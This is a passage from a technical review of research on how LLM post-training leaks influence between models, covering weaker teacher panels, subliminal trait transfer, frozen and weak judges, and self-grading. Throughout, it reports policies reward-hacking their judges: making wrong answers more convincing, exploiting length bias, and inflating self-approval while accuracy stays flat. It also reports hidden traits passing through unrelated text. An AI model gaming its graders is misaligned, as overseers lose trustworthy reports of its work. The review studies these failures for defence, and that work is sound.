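This looks much less like imitation of the weaker model than the other methods do. The scorer wrote none of the answers, and it is unlikely to have known more than an 8B model about 85 fields. Each choice of the best and worst of four answers conveys at most 3.6 bits. The policy also recovered an ability it had before the deceptive fine-tuning. The same training had little effect on models that had never learned to deceive, as we would expect if it mostly restores existing abilities.

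But the policy did train on some of the clones' text, because the preferred answers came from them. It was therefore partly imitating a model very similar to its earlier self. If the answers came from a mixed panel, the same procedure would train the policy on the panel's text, and the small scorer would only select which parts.

Peer prediction also depends on the participants' errors not being too similar. If most of them share a misconception, an answer that repeats it will predict the others' answers well and earn a high score. The mathematical guarantee is that, under its assumptions, a participant can't expect to gain by being the only one to misreport its beliefs. It doesn't ensure that those beliefs are correct. Qiu and colleagues list collusion between participants as an unsolved problem.

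### Subliminal learning

All three definitions of "weaker" concern accuracy, so a panel member can satisfy any of them and still pass on other traits. This can happen through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated text. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original result, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

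Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting weights. In a simplified version of the theory, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. J is the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some text change with its weights. On that text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step to close the gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ, and the overlap between that step and δ is

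δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the expression is no longer a square, so the step could move the student toward the trait or away from it.

Later work suggests that shared weights matter a lot but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

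| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia, 160M and 410M parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

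Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. After training, a student that started from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama student had never named it in 1,000 answers.

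Studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappears when training updates all the weights instead of a small LoRA add-on, and that it depends heavily on details such as the system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Both findings could be correct if the effect survives full training only in some models or at some settings.

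Skills can pass in this way as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on its answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a related setup, a control trained on the original model's own answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. The researchers also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no training text could have contained. A student learned part of this task from word lists and ordinary answers when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but it learned only the format when it was fine-tuned on the teacher's sampled text. A developer who checks a panel only on its average maths score would miss skills like these.

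For subliminal learning, a panel member's relation to the policy matters more than its score. A fine-tuned variant or earlier checkpoint of the policy shares its starting weights, so it is more likely to pass on hidden traits than a smaller model from the same family, which usually has different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared the instruction-trained and extended-thinking variants of OLMo-3-7B. The internal direction linked to a trait in one variant also helped predict the numbers the other wrote under that trait, which did not happen across model families.

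Drawing the panel from different model families is only a partial defence, because panel members write in ordinary language, which can carry more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. But every experiment here trained the student on the teacher's text or probabilities. None shows a trait passing from text that the policy only reads, so a loss mask probably gives more protection from subliminal learning than a weak panel does.

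### Inherited style

A weaker model can also change the policy's reasoning for the worse. A model fine-tuned on another model's everyday chat answers often scores lower on long maths problems, even though the chat contains little or no maths. Its scores on multiple-choice tests that require a one-token answer change much less. Text from a stronger model can cause the same drop, so learning to be as bad as the teacher can't be the whole explanation.

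The more likely reason is that the student starts to reason in a style it hasn't practiced. For instance, a Qwen model trained on answers from a small Llama model stops setting out its mathematics in its usual format. The damage is mostly shallow, since the student often regains most of its score after a little training on answers it wrote before the change, or when its solution is started with some of its own earlier text.

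This may explain why learning from a weak teacher helped the W2SR students and hurt R1-Distill-7B. The W2SR students were base or lightly specialised models with little practice reasoning at length, so even a weak teacher's style was an improvement. R1-Distill-7B already had a way of reasoning that worked. The two studies also used different training methods, so this explanation is only plausible. If it's right, developers should be most careful with a panel's text late in post-training, when the policy's own reasoning is most developed and the text could do the most damage.

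A panel member with low scores may still have learned its style from a stronger model. R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. A panel that included it could pass on the habits of a model much stronger than the policy, even if R1-Distill-1.5B failed most of the test questions. Developers who restrict a panel to weaker models should therefore also check what those models were trained on.

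### What a weaker-only panel gives up

Using a weaker panel rules out the most on the hardest questions, where the policy most needs help. Suppose the policy always fails a certain set of questions. If three panel members each independently solve 20% of them, the panel as a whole solves 49%. If each solves only 5%, the panel solves 14%. For the other 86%, it can provide only more wrong attempts. A policy can still learn from those, as ZPPO's wrong-answers prompts showed, but it can't compare them with a correct one. A weak panel's mistakes may also be too obvious to be good practice for a policy whose own mistakes are subtler.

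W2SR gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by using only weaker teachers. With unfiltered solutions, the 32B student averaged 45.4% after learning from the 1.5B teacher, 56.4% from a 7B teacher and 58.7% from a 14B teacher. Only the 1.5B teacher was weaker than the untrained student, so a rule against stronger teachers would have lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought the same student to 59.6%. A developer with enough compute for reinforcement learning would therefore gain no accuracy from the weak teacher, though it provides part of the same improvement with less compute.

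Developers at the frontier have no such choice, but others can still learn something from a panel of only weaker models, as long as they claim less from the results. If the policy learns to solve questions that no panel member can solve, it didn't copy those answers from the panel. It may still have learned how to reach them from a panel member's way of working. The W2SR students learned this way from a teacher that scored 16 to 20 points lower than they eventually did.

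## What do frozen reference models and frozen judges still pass on?

Freezing a model doesn't stop another model from learning from it. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from a teacher whose weights usually stay fixed. ZPPO's policies also learned from a frozen teacher.

Freezing a reference model or judge keeps its weights from changing, but each update to the policy still depends on those weights as well as the policy's own. On-policy distillation, for example, uses the same advantage formula whether or not the teacher is learning. Freezing the teacher may even make copying more complete, because the target stays still. If each step closed 1% of the remaining gap between student and teacher, 95% of the initial gap would be gone after 300 steps.

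### What freezing controls

Freezing does prevent the panel and the policy from adapting to each other. If the panel trains alongside the policy, a panel member can pick up a technique from the policy, improve it and pass it back, and afterwards nobody can tell which model it came from. With a frozen panel, the developer can keep the weights and check later what each member could already do before the run.

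Freezing also stops a weaker panel from getting stronger. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters side by side. The small model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 33.8% to 49.3%, passing the large model's starting score of 41.2%. The large model improved even more, so the small one was still weaker at the end, but nothing in the procedure guaranteed that it would be.

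For a judge, the main benefit is that scores stay comparable over a run. If J(θ, φ) is the average reward that judge φ gives policy θ, the change between two points in training is

J(θ₁, φ₁) − J(θ₀, φ₀) = [J(θ₁, φ₀) − J(θ₀, φ₀)] + [J(θ₁, φ₁) − J(θ₁, φ₀)]

The first bracket measures the change in the policy using the original judge's scores, and the second measures the change in the judge. Freezing the judge makes the second bracket zero, so a rising reward must come from the policy. The rise doesn't show that the policy's answers are getting better, since the policy may just be getting better at earning high scores from that judge.

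### A frozen partner and a learning partner

The same study by Zhang and colleagues has the most direct comparison of a frozen partner with one that keeps learning. In their method, HACPO, two models answer the same maths questions, a rule marks the answers, and each model trains on its own answers and its partner's.

The method adjusts for differences in ability. If the policy earns an average reward of 0.4 on a batch and its partner earns 0.6, the code multiplies the partner's rewards by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, before they enter the policy's baseline. This keeps a stronger partner from lowering the advantages of the policy's own answers. The code also multiplies the advantages of the partner's answers by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so that the policy learns more from a stronger partner, and it gives less weight to answers that are improbable under the policy. Pooling answers without these adjustments left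 the 1.7B model at 42.5%, below the 46.7% it reached by training alone.

An experiment in the appendix froze the 4B partner and trained only the 1.7B model. The table compares that run with the alternatives. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole answer. The last column leaves out AIME 2025 and AMC23, which have only 30 and 40 questions.

| Training of the 1.7B model | 4B model during this training | Average of seven tests | Average of the five larger tests |
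|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| On-policy distillation | Frozen, untrained | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| On-policy distillation and GRPO | Frozen, untrained | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| On-policy distillation and GRPO | Frozen after its own reinforcement learning | 46.0 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (GSPO) | Not used | 46.7 | 53.5 |
| HACPO | Frozen, untrained | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| HACPO | Learning | 49.3 | 55.6 |

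On the full average, the policy did 1.5 points better without the frozen partner. Much of this comes from AIME 2025, where the policy scored 3.3% with the frozen partner and 22.5% with the learning partner. This small test accounts for two thirds of the 4.1-point gap between the two runs' averages. On the five larger tests, the frozen partner added about 1 point to training alone and the learning partner about 2. Even these differences are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report only one run with the frozen partner. Its 67.2% on MATH-500 falls within the 67.0% to 69.0% range of five repeated runs with a learning partner.

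They attribute the advantage of joint training to the partner's answers changing as it learns. This is plausible, because the frozen 4B model averaged 41.2%, which the 1.7B model can exceed by itself, so the frozen model probably didn't stay ahead for long. The distillation rows also support this explanation. Both teachers in the GRPO versions were frozen, but the one that had first gone through reinforcement learning produced a student that scored 5 points higher. What a frozen model can pass on depends on what it had learned before the developer froze it.

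HACPO trains the policy directly on its partner's answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about leakage, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the policy came to reason like its partner. The results do suggest that a frozen partner passes on less over a long training run because the policy becomes more capable than the partner. A developer can't count on that if the partner starts out much more capable than the policy.

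### What a score teaches

By the earlier count, a ten-point score carries at most 3.3 bits per answer. To see what those bits teach, split the score R into c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and e, which is everything else that affects the score. The expected update splits in the same way:

Cov(R, ∇ log π) = Cov(c, ∇ log π) + Cov(e, ∇ log π)

If e is random noise, the second term averages to zero and the policy learns only correctness from the judge. If the judge consistently gives higher scores to a certain way of writing or arguing, the second term pushes the policy towards it.

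GRPO can magnify such preferences. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly four times, and the judge scores the answers 0.92, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88. A rule-based check would give all four a 1, so every advantage would be zero. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, which is only 0.016, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. These are as large as the advantages that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. As the policy masters its training questions, a growing share of what it learns can therefore come from the judge's preferences.

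Some researchers use a judge's scores to distil on purpose. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Galactica-125M, a very small model, to solve school maths problems by writing short Python programs. Qwen3-8B, 64 times larger, judged each program. It had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the program solved the problem, and the reward was

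R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

with anything below 0.35 counted as 0. If the judge gave "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, the reward was 0.75. The judge never wrote a solution, and training on its scores alone needed no answer key.

After a short period of supervised fine-tuning, the student solved 21.8% of GSM8K test problems. Reinforcement learning on the same questions raised this to 30.5% with the correct answers and to 29.2% with the judge's scores alone. The gain from the judge's scores doesn't require any transfer of reasoning, because the judge was good at telling right programs from wrong ones. Given one of each, it scored the right one higher 88% of the time.

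A later comparison is harder to explain by correctness alone. Shen and colleagues added 385,000 unlabeled questions and a second judge, a 6.7B model already trained to rank solutions to GSM8K problems. The student reached 40.1%, compared with 36.0% when they used the correct answers to the extra questions instead of the judges' scores. If the scores can train a better student than the correct answers do, they must contain something useful besides the right answers.

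Shen and colleagues describe the student as internalising the judge's "latent reasoning capabilities". The judge's finer grading may be enough to explain the result, since the answer-based reward gave 0.1 to every program that ran but produced a wrong answer, however close it came. Results on other tests also make the claim look doubtful. On SVAMP, a different set of school maths problems, the student trained with correct answers scored 51.0% and the one trained with judges scored 42.6%. On GSM-Plus, which contains altered GSM8K problems, the student trained with correct answers scored 1.4 points higher. The student trained with judges did clearly better on GSM8K, but the second judge had learned from that benchmark. Nobody compared the student's programs with the judge's own, so it is unclear whether the student picked up any of the judge's reasoning.

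### Learning a judge's weaknesses

A policy can also learn what a judge fails to detect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who trained two Qwen models side by side.) They studied general requests, which have no answer key, and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold standard.

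gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models, the judges, then learned to predict those scores, some directly and others after reasoning. Most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, but two learned only from its scores. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, for up to 1,200 steps in the main runs. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

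Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters on which 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | What it received from gpt-oss-120b | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | Scores and a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
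| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Every judge ended up giving high rewards to the policies trained with it. gpt-oss-120b disagreed about the policies trained with the judges in the first four rows, which is the usual sign of reward hacking, where a policy earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. But it also gave high scores to the policies trained with the last two judges, apparently because those judges had learned from its reasoning. Agreement on existing responses doesn't explain the difference, since the 4B judge in the fifth row agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than either of the 14B judges did.

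But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses, they found that all of them failed to do what the user had asked. The policy had learned to write text that gpt-oss-120b overrated. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times didn't fix the problem. The same policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing on a separate benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

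So the policy learned something about gpt-oss-120b without training on any of its text. The most natural explanation is that the small judges picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and the policy found those weaknesses by trial and error. Some of the weaknesses are probably common to many language models, since the same text also fooled GPT-4.1. This leakage is unwelcome because the policy absorbed the judge's mistakes without showing any sign of absorbing its skill.

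The study also shows that freezing the judge at the start of a run can be too late to keep out another model's influence. A developer might train a small judge in-house, freeze it and regard it as independent of outside models. But if the judge learned from a stronger model's reasoning, that model still influences the rewards. The effect can also take a long time to appear. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so a check at step 500 would have missed the effect.

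### When the judge is related to the panel

A judge may also favour answers that resemble a related model's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the copies' answers against each other.

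The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the 50% average. The score averages this excess across the two judges. With Mistral-7B as the student, two of the three pairs of judges showed the bias. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama.

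For the first of those pairs, Li and colleagues also varied what the students received from the larger models.

| What the student received | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Full answers, as training targets | 23.6% |
| Only a choice between two answers, used for DPO | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

The middle row is the closest to an outside judge, because the larger model contributed only preferences and no text. The bias there was about a fifth as large as with full answers. The true bias may be smaller, since it measured 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other, and the −2.7% in the last row suggests that differences of a few points can arise by chance. This is reasonable evidence that preferences alone pass on much less than text does, but only weak evidence that they pass on anything.

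The students picked up largely style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three models a student had learned from was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. (These runs used a newer Gemini judge, so the starting figure is lower.) The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and stronger on writing and programming.

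This becomes a problem when a training run has both a panel and an outside judge. If the judge is related to a panel member, it may give higher scores to answers in which the policy has borrowed that member's style. The reward then reinforces the borrowing, even if a loss mask covers the panel's text. Li and colleagues measured bias in evaluation, with models from 2024, and did not use the judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Still, their results suggest choosing a judge from outside the panel's families. The bias score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the one that wrote the answers, and to 2.8% when it came from another series in the same family. But a judge trained on another model's output may have picked up that model's preferences, so the developer also has to check where the judge's training data came from.

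### A judge that is too weak

A policy can learn less from a weak judge, but it can also become more capable than the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of this on competition maths, where the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against correct answers that they didn't use for training. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The reward for each answer was the share of favourable verdicts across eight samples from the judge. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

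They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the right and wrong answers that it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness. It is more informative than the reward. Suppose, for example, that the policy gets 70% of questions right throughout training but learns to make its wrong answers more convincing.

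| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20% | 80% |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Extra reward for being right | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The reward goes up although the policy is no better at maths. Worse, the policy now gains very little reward for solving a question correctly, so training has almost stopped teaching it maths.

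Similarly, when the policy in the experiment trained only on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When rewards were based on the correct answers, the peak was 77.3%.

The frozen judge's behaviour also changed. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the policy had learned to write answers that drew a less careful response. Freezing a judge fixes how it responds to a given text, but training the policy still changes the texts it receives.

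### Adding a critic

Debate improved the results. The policy wrote a solution, then critiqued it under a different prompt, and the frozen judge read both. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to training with the correct answers, and stayed near that level as training continued. The judge's MCC also held up much longer. Because the policy wrote both the solution and the critique, debate helped the judge without bringing in another model's reasoning.

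Some of the extra stability might come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. But slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used frozen outside models as critics and did no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn together with the policy. HACPO's results also suggest this, although the partner model there supplied solutions rather than critiques. A frozen critic keeps checking for the same kinds of mistakes while the policy learns to make different ones. The critic that worked best was the policy itself, which is convenient for a developer worried about leakage.

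The critic can mislead the judge too. With no limit on the length of its critiques, it won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the debate balanced but ruled out detailed explanations. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) had a mixed result with a similar set-up, in which a Qwen3-30B policy became more accurate at maths but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because of the task, which the Qwen policy had nearly mastered before training began.

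Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. The policy exploited it sooner. A single critique gave some protection, and letting the policy reply to the critique gave more. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with one critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

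### How a frozen judge goes out of date

A judge's accuracy always depends on the text it is judging. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on responses from a range of other models, and the agreement figures came from more responses of the same kind. Once the policies began to write differently, those figures were weak evidence of how well the judges were doing. Policies took longer to exploit larger judges, but every policy trained with a judge that scored directly eventually exploited it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

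In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the debate paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. Their experiments can't establish this for every judge, but the case of gpt-oss-120b makes it more plausible. They also expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, so judges older and weaker than the policy may become normal.

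One remedy is to replace or retrain the judge from time to time, but then scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable, and the new judge introduces its own preferences. A sensible compromise is to keep the judge frozen within each stage of training and change it only between stages. If the old and new judges both score the same stored answers, the developer can see how much of a jump in reward comes from the change of judge.

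Only developers who hold a judge's weights can be sure it is frozen. Those who use a judge through a company's API may not get to choose whether it changes. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a late experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. Liu and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 as their benchmark judge partly because its versions were easier to track.

### Strong judge or weak judge?

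Researchers have repeatedly seen policies exploit weak judges and lose accuracy as a result. There is much less evidence that a strong judge passes on its own reasoning through its scores. That evidence consists of a small bias after preference training and a claim that Shen and colleagues made but didn't test. For tasks with definite answers, a developer should therefore probably worry more about a judge that is too weak.

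Choosing a judge is harder for open-ended tasks, because the judge's preferences matter most there and there is no answer key to check them against. Using a stronger judge doesn't fully prevent undeserved high scores, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave them.

A developer can limit what the policy learns from a strong judge by having the judge label each answer only as acceptable or not acceptable. Every acceptable answer then gets the same reward, so the policy learns the judge's threshold but not its preferences among good answers. This removes the finer grading that may have helped Shen and colleagues' student, and the policy can still learn to produce bad answers that the judge accepts.

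Another option is to use the strong judge only as an auditor and keep its scores out of the rewards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a similar setup for future experiments on open-ended tasks, with small models as the policy and training judge and a more powerful model standing in for the correct answers. An auditor that only scores samples from the policy does not affect the training updates. If the developer uses its scores to pick the best of 20 saved versions of the policy, that choice passes on at most 4.3 bits of information over the whole run. But the auditor has to be independent of the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b was in effect the auditor, and it failed to detect the problem when the training judges had learned from its own reasoning.

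## What changes when the policy grades its own answers?

An outside judge, strong or weak, brings its own knowledge and preferences into the reward, while a self-judge adds none from outside the policy. The self-judge's score for an answer y to a question x is R(x, y; φ), where φ is the judge's weights. Since φ comes from the policy, a panel member can affect the score only through y, and only if the policy read that member's text before answering.

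Self-grading stops other models from influencing the policy through the rewards they assign, but the policy can still pick up their reasoning from the prompt. A policy can often recognise a good idea that it wouldn't have thought of, so it may give its own answer a high score for a step it borrowed from the panel.

Other models' reasoning can again influence the policy through the reward if the code shows the panel's attempts to the self-judge. The score becomes R(x, y, z; φ), where z is the panel's text, and the judge can reward answers for agreeing with z. If three panel members all answer 41, a judge that has read their attempts will probably mark 41 right whether or not it could have solved the problem. (A copy of the policy that scores tokens while seeing a worked solution has the same problem.) The code should therefore give the self-judge only the question and the policy's answer.

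### Which copy grades, and how

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, had one model write several answers to a prompt and score them, then trained it on pairs made of the best- and worst-scoring answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes later versions of this approach. Meta-Rewarding also trains the model's judging by having it compare its own judgments, and another version scores individual steps in maths problems. Many of these methods still rely on people for initial training data, prompts or the format of the judgments.

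A self-judge can use the policy's current weights or a frozen copy. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen self-judge as a baseline. An untrained copy of the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, takes the question, the available evidence and one answer as input, and the reward is 1 if it outputs "Yes" and 0 otherwise.

A frozen copy of the policy is a safer judge against leakage. If the judge uses the policy's current weights, anything the policy absorbs from the panel also reaches the judge. For example, if the policy picks up a panel member's habit of using proof by contradiction, the judge may start scoring such proofs higher, which would strengthen the habit. A copy frozen before the run can't acquire this bias from the panel, though it goes out of date like any other frozen judge.

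The judge can read a finished answer and decide whether it is right, or it can solve the question from scratch and check whether the two final answers match. The second method, called blind solving, behaves very differently in training.

### Approval without accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Zhou used an answer key only to measure true accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a short structured format and switching off extended reasoning.

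On the 1,319 test questions, the 4B policy's approval of its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The gap between approval and accuracy is

approval − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

where a is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and T the share of right answers that it accepts. Before training, F was 65% and T was 96%, which gives a gap of 51 points. Afterwards it was 74 points.

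The gap can never exceed 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time can overrate itself by up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Zhou's results fit this limit. When the policies could reason at length, their accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Self-grading is therefore least reliable on questions the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where a panel would be most useful.

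A control run also used DPO but based the preferences on the correct answers. The gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. So the self-judge, not DPO, caused the inflation.

Training made the policy's wrong answers more convincing to other models as well as to itself. The untrained 4B judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. The judge was identical in both measurements, so the change must have come from the answers. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Training with the Llama model as the judge still left a gap of 40 points. A developer who replaced the self-judge with an outside judge of this kind would bring in another model's preferences without solving the problem.

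Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and the results varied by seed. The table gives results on 256 test questions.

| Seed | Approval before | Approval after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.652 | 0.813 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.863 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.598 | 0.242 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 0.816 | 0.242 | 0.254 |
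| 4 | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

In three of the five seeds, approval rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy hardly moved. In the other two, approval didn't rise. A developer who ran only seed 4 could have concluded that self-grading was harmless.

Reinforcement learning with a frozen judge can go wrong in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO on GSM8K with judges that answered only "Yes" or "No". The closest case to a self-judge paired a policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the instruction-tuned version of that model, so the two shared a base model but not their later training. Over 150 steps, the judge's acceptance of answers to new questions rose from 78% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, accuracy rose about 5 points. A 7B judge prevented the decline but didn't produce a clear gain.

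Wang also found that accuracy during training can be misleading. After 50 steps with a 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points. When it always wrote its most probable next token, the rise was 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. So training had mostly made the policy's samples agree with the answers it already favoured. The same thing happened early in training when the reward came from correct answers, so it doesn't show that the judge was fooled. But it could make a self-graded policy appear to be learning to solve new problems.

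### Solving the question afresh

Telling the judge to be careful didn't help much, apparently because a judge that starts from a fluent solution tends to follow it. When Zhou instructed the judge to work out the problem itself and reject answers when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time. Blind solving, which hides the policy's answer from the judge, also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of right ones.

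Blind solving also worked as a training reward under strict self-grading, with Qwen3-4B as both policy and solver and no other model involved in the grading. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds.

A blind solver can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. As the judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions, which limits its false-positive rate to 7%. As the policy, the same model solved only 20% to 30% of them, because the answer format suppressed its reasoning. The remedy depends heavily on the solver being much better than the policy at using the same knowledge.

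If the solver works under the same conditions as the policy, the reward is far less useful. Suppose the policy answers 41 in 50% of its samples, 31 in 30% and 36 in 20%. A solver with the same answer distribution will match those answers at the same rates, so their average rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training then makes 41 more common, which helps if 41 is right but makes the policy wrong more consistently if the right answer is 31. The reward is effectively a vote among the policy's own samples, so it can't correct a mistake that the policy usually makes.

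Making a judge commit to its own solution before grading can increase over-approval if the judge is a weak solver. In a programming experiment without training, a judge picked from 16 programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written for each problem. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, approval of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 58.8 points. Making it commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 63.7 points. For an 8B judge, the same step narrowed the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points.

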